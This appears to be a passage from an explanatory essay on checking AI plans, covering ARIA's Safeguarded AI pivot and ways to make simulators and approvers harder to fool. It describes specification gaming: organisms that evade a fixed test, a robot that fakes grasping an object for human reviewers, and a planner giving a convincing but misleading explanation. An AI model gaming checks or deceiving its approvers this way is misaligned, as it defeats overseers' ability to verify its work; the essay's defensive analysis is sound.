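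The programme has since changed course because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon gain many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Existing projects on physical applications will continue to their planned end, and the whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for cybersecurity as open.

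ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world. But the programme will now do less to test whether people can build adequate models of physical and social systems. Software is easier to model because its code exactly describes much of what it does. An earlier American military programme showed that formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The work needed for a proof grew quickly with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes AI can reduce it.

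It is harder to get a bad plan past a proof checker than past a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. People still have to trust the specification and the assumptions, though. A proof doesn't protect against a harm that nobody thought to specify, like the online shop's missing invoices.

### Ways to make a weaker checker harder to beat

One remedy is to restrict the planner to conditions in which someone has compared the simulator with reality. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) shows why this can be necessary with a five-state example. In the simulator, the shortest route to the goal passes through a state from which the real robot can't recover, so the best simulated policy always fails in reality. A restriction would rule out that route, but its strictness is hard to set. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*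 (2026) notes that a strict limit discards useful simulated experience, while a loose one admits states that the model can't predict. A restriction also covers only the variables that people thought to record.

Another option is to check the plan in a second simulator that is hidden from the planner. If a planner uses one simulator to pick the best of 100 plans that all have a true value of zero, the winner scores about 2.5 in that simulator. In a second simulator with independent errors, it scores zero on average. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it scores about 1.25 on average in the second. Rerunning the plan with a smaller time step or different collision code would also expose many of the exploits that evolution found.

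Hiding a simulator's design from the planner gives less protection each time the planner learns whether its plan passed and tries again. Lehman and colleagues describe a study in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tested simulated organisms in isolation and removed any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms had no access to the test's design, but the test always used the same inputs, and organisms that stopped reproducing when they met those inputs survived. After Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some still passed the test. Tracking reproduction in the live population finally worked. An AI planner might not need repeated attempts, since it could guess from published software and engineering textbooks what a hidden simulator is likely to omit.

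Developers can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. In the example with 90 familiar plans and ten new ones, subtracting twice the standard deviation of the error would usually give a familiar plan the highest score. But this requires a good estimate of the simulator's uncertainty. Singh tested a common method, which runs several predictors and measures how much they disagree. Disagreement ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but its estimates of their size were far too low. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A penalty based on disagreement may therefore steer the planner away from the worst predictions, but an approver shouldn't use it as a safety margin.

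Finally, the approver can require the planner to explain how its plan works. This would have exposed several of the exploits above. An engineer would reject brakes that stop a heavy bomber with no force, and the physicists saw at once that carbon atoms can't all occupy one point. But a more capable planner could give a convincing explanation that leaves out the part that matters. A robot misled people in a similar way in a 2017 case that Dharna and colleagues include. People judged from video whether its hand was holding an object, and it learned to place the hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to hold the object.

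Explanations are more useful when they include predictions that someone can easily test. A planner that proposes draining the mine with a single machine would have to state how much work the machine does at an effort of 10. If the planner had relied on the frictionless simulator, a short test at that effort would show that its prediction was wrong, even if the approver knew nothing about friction.
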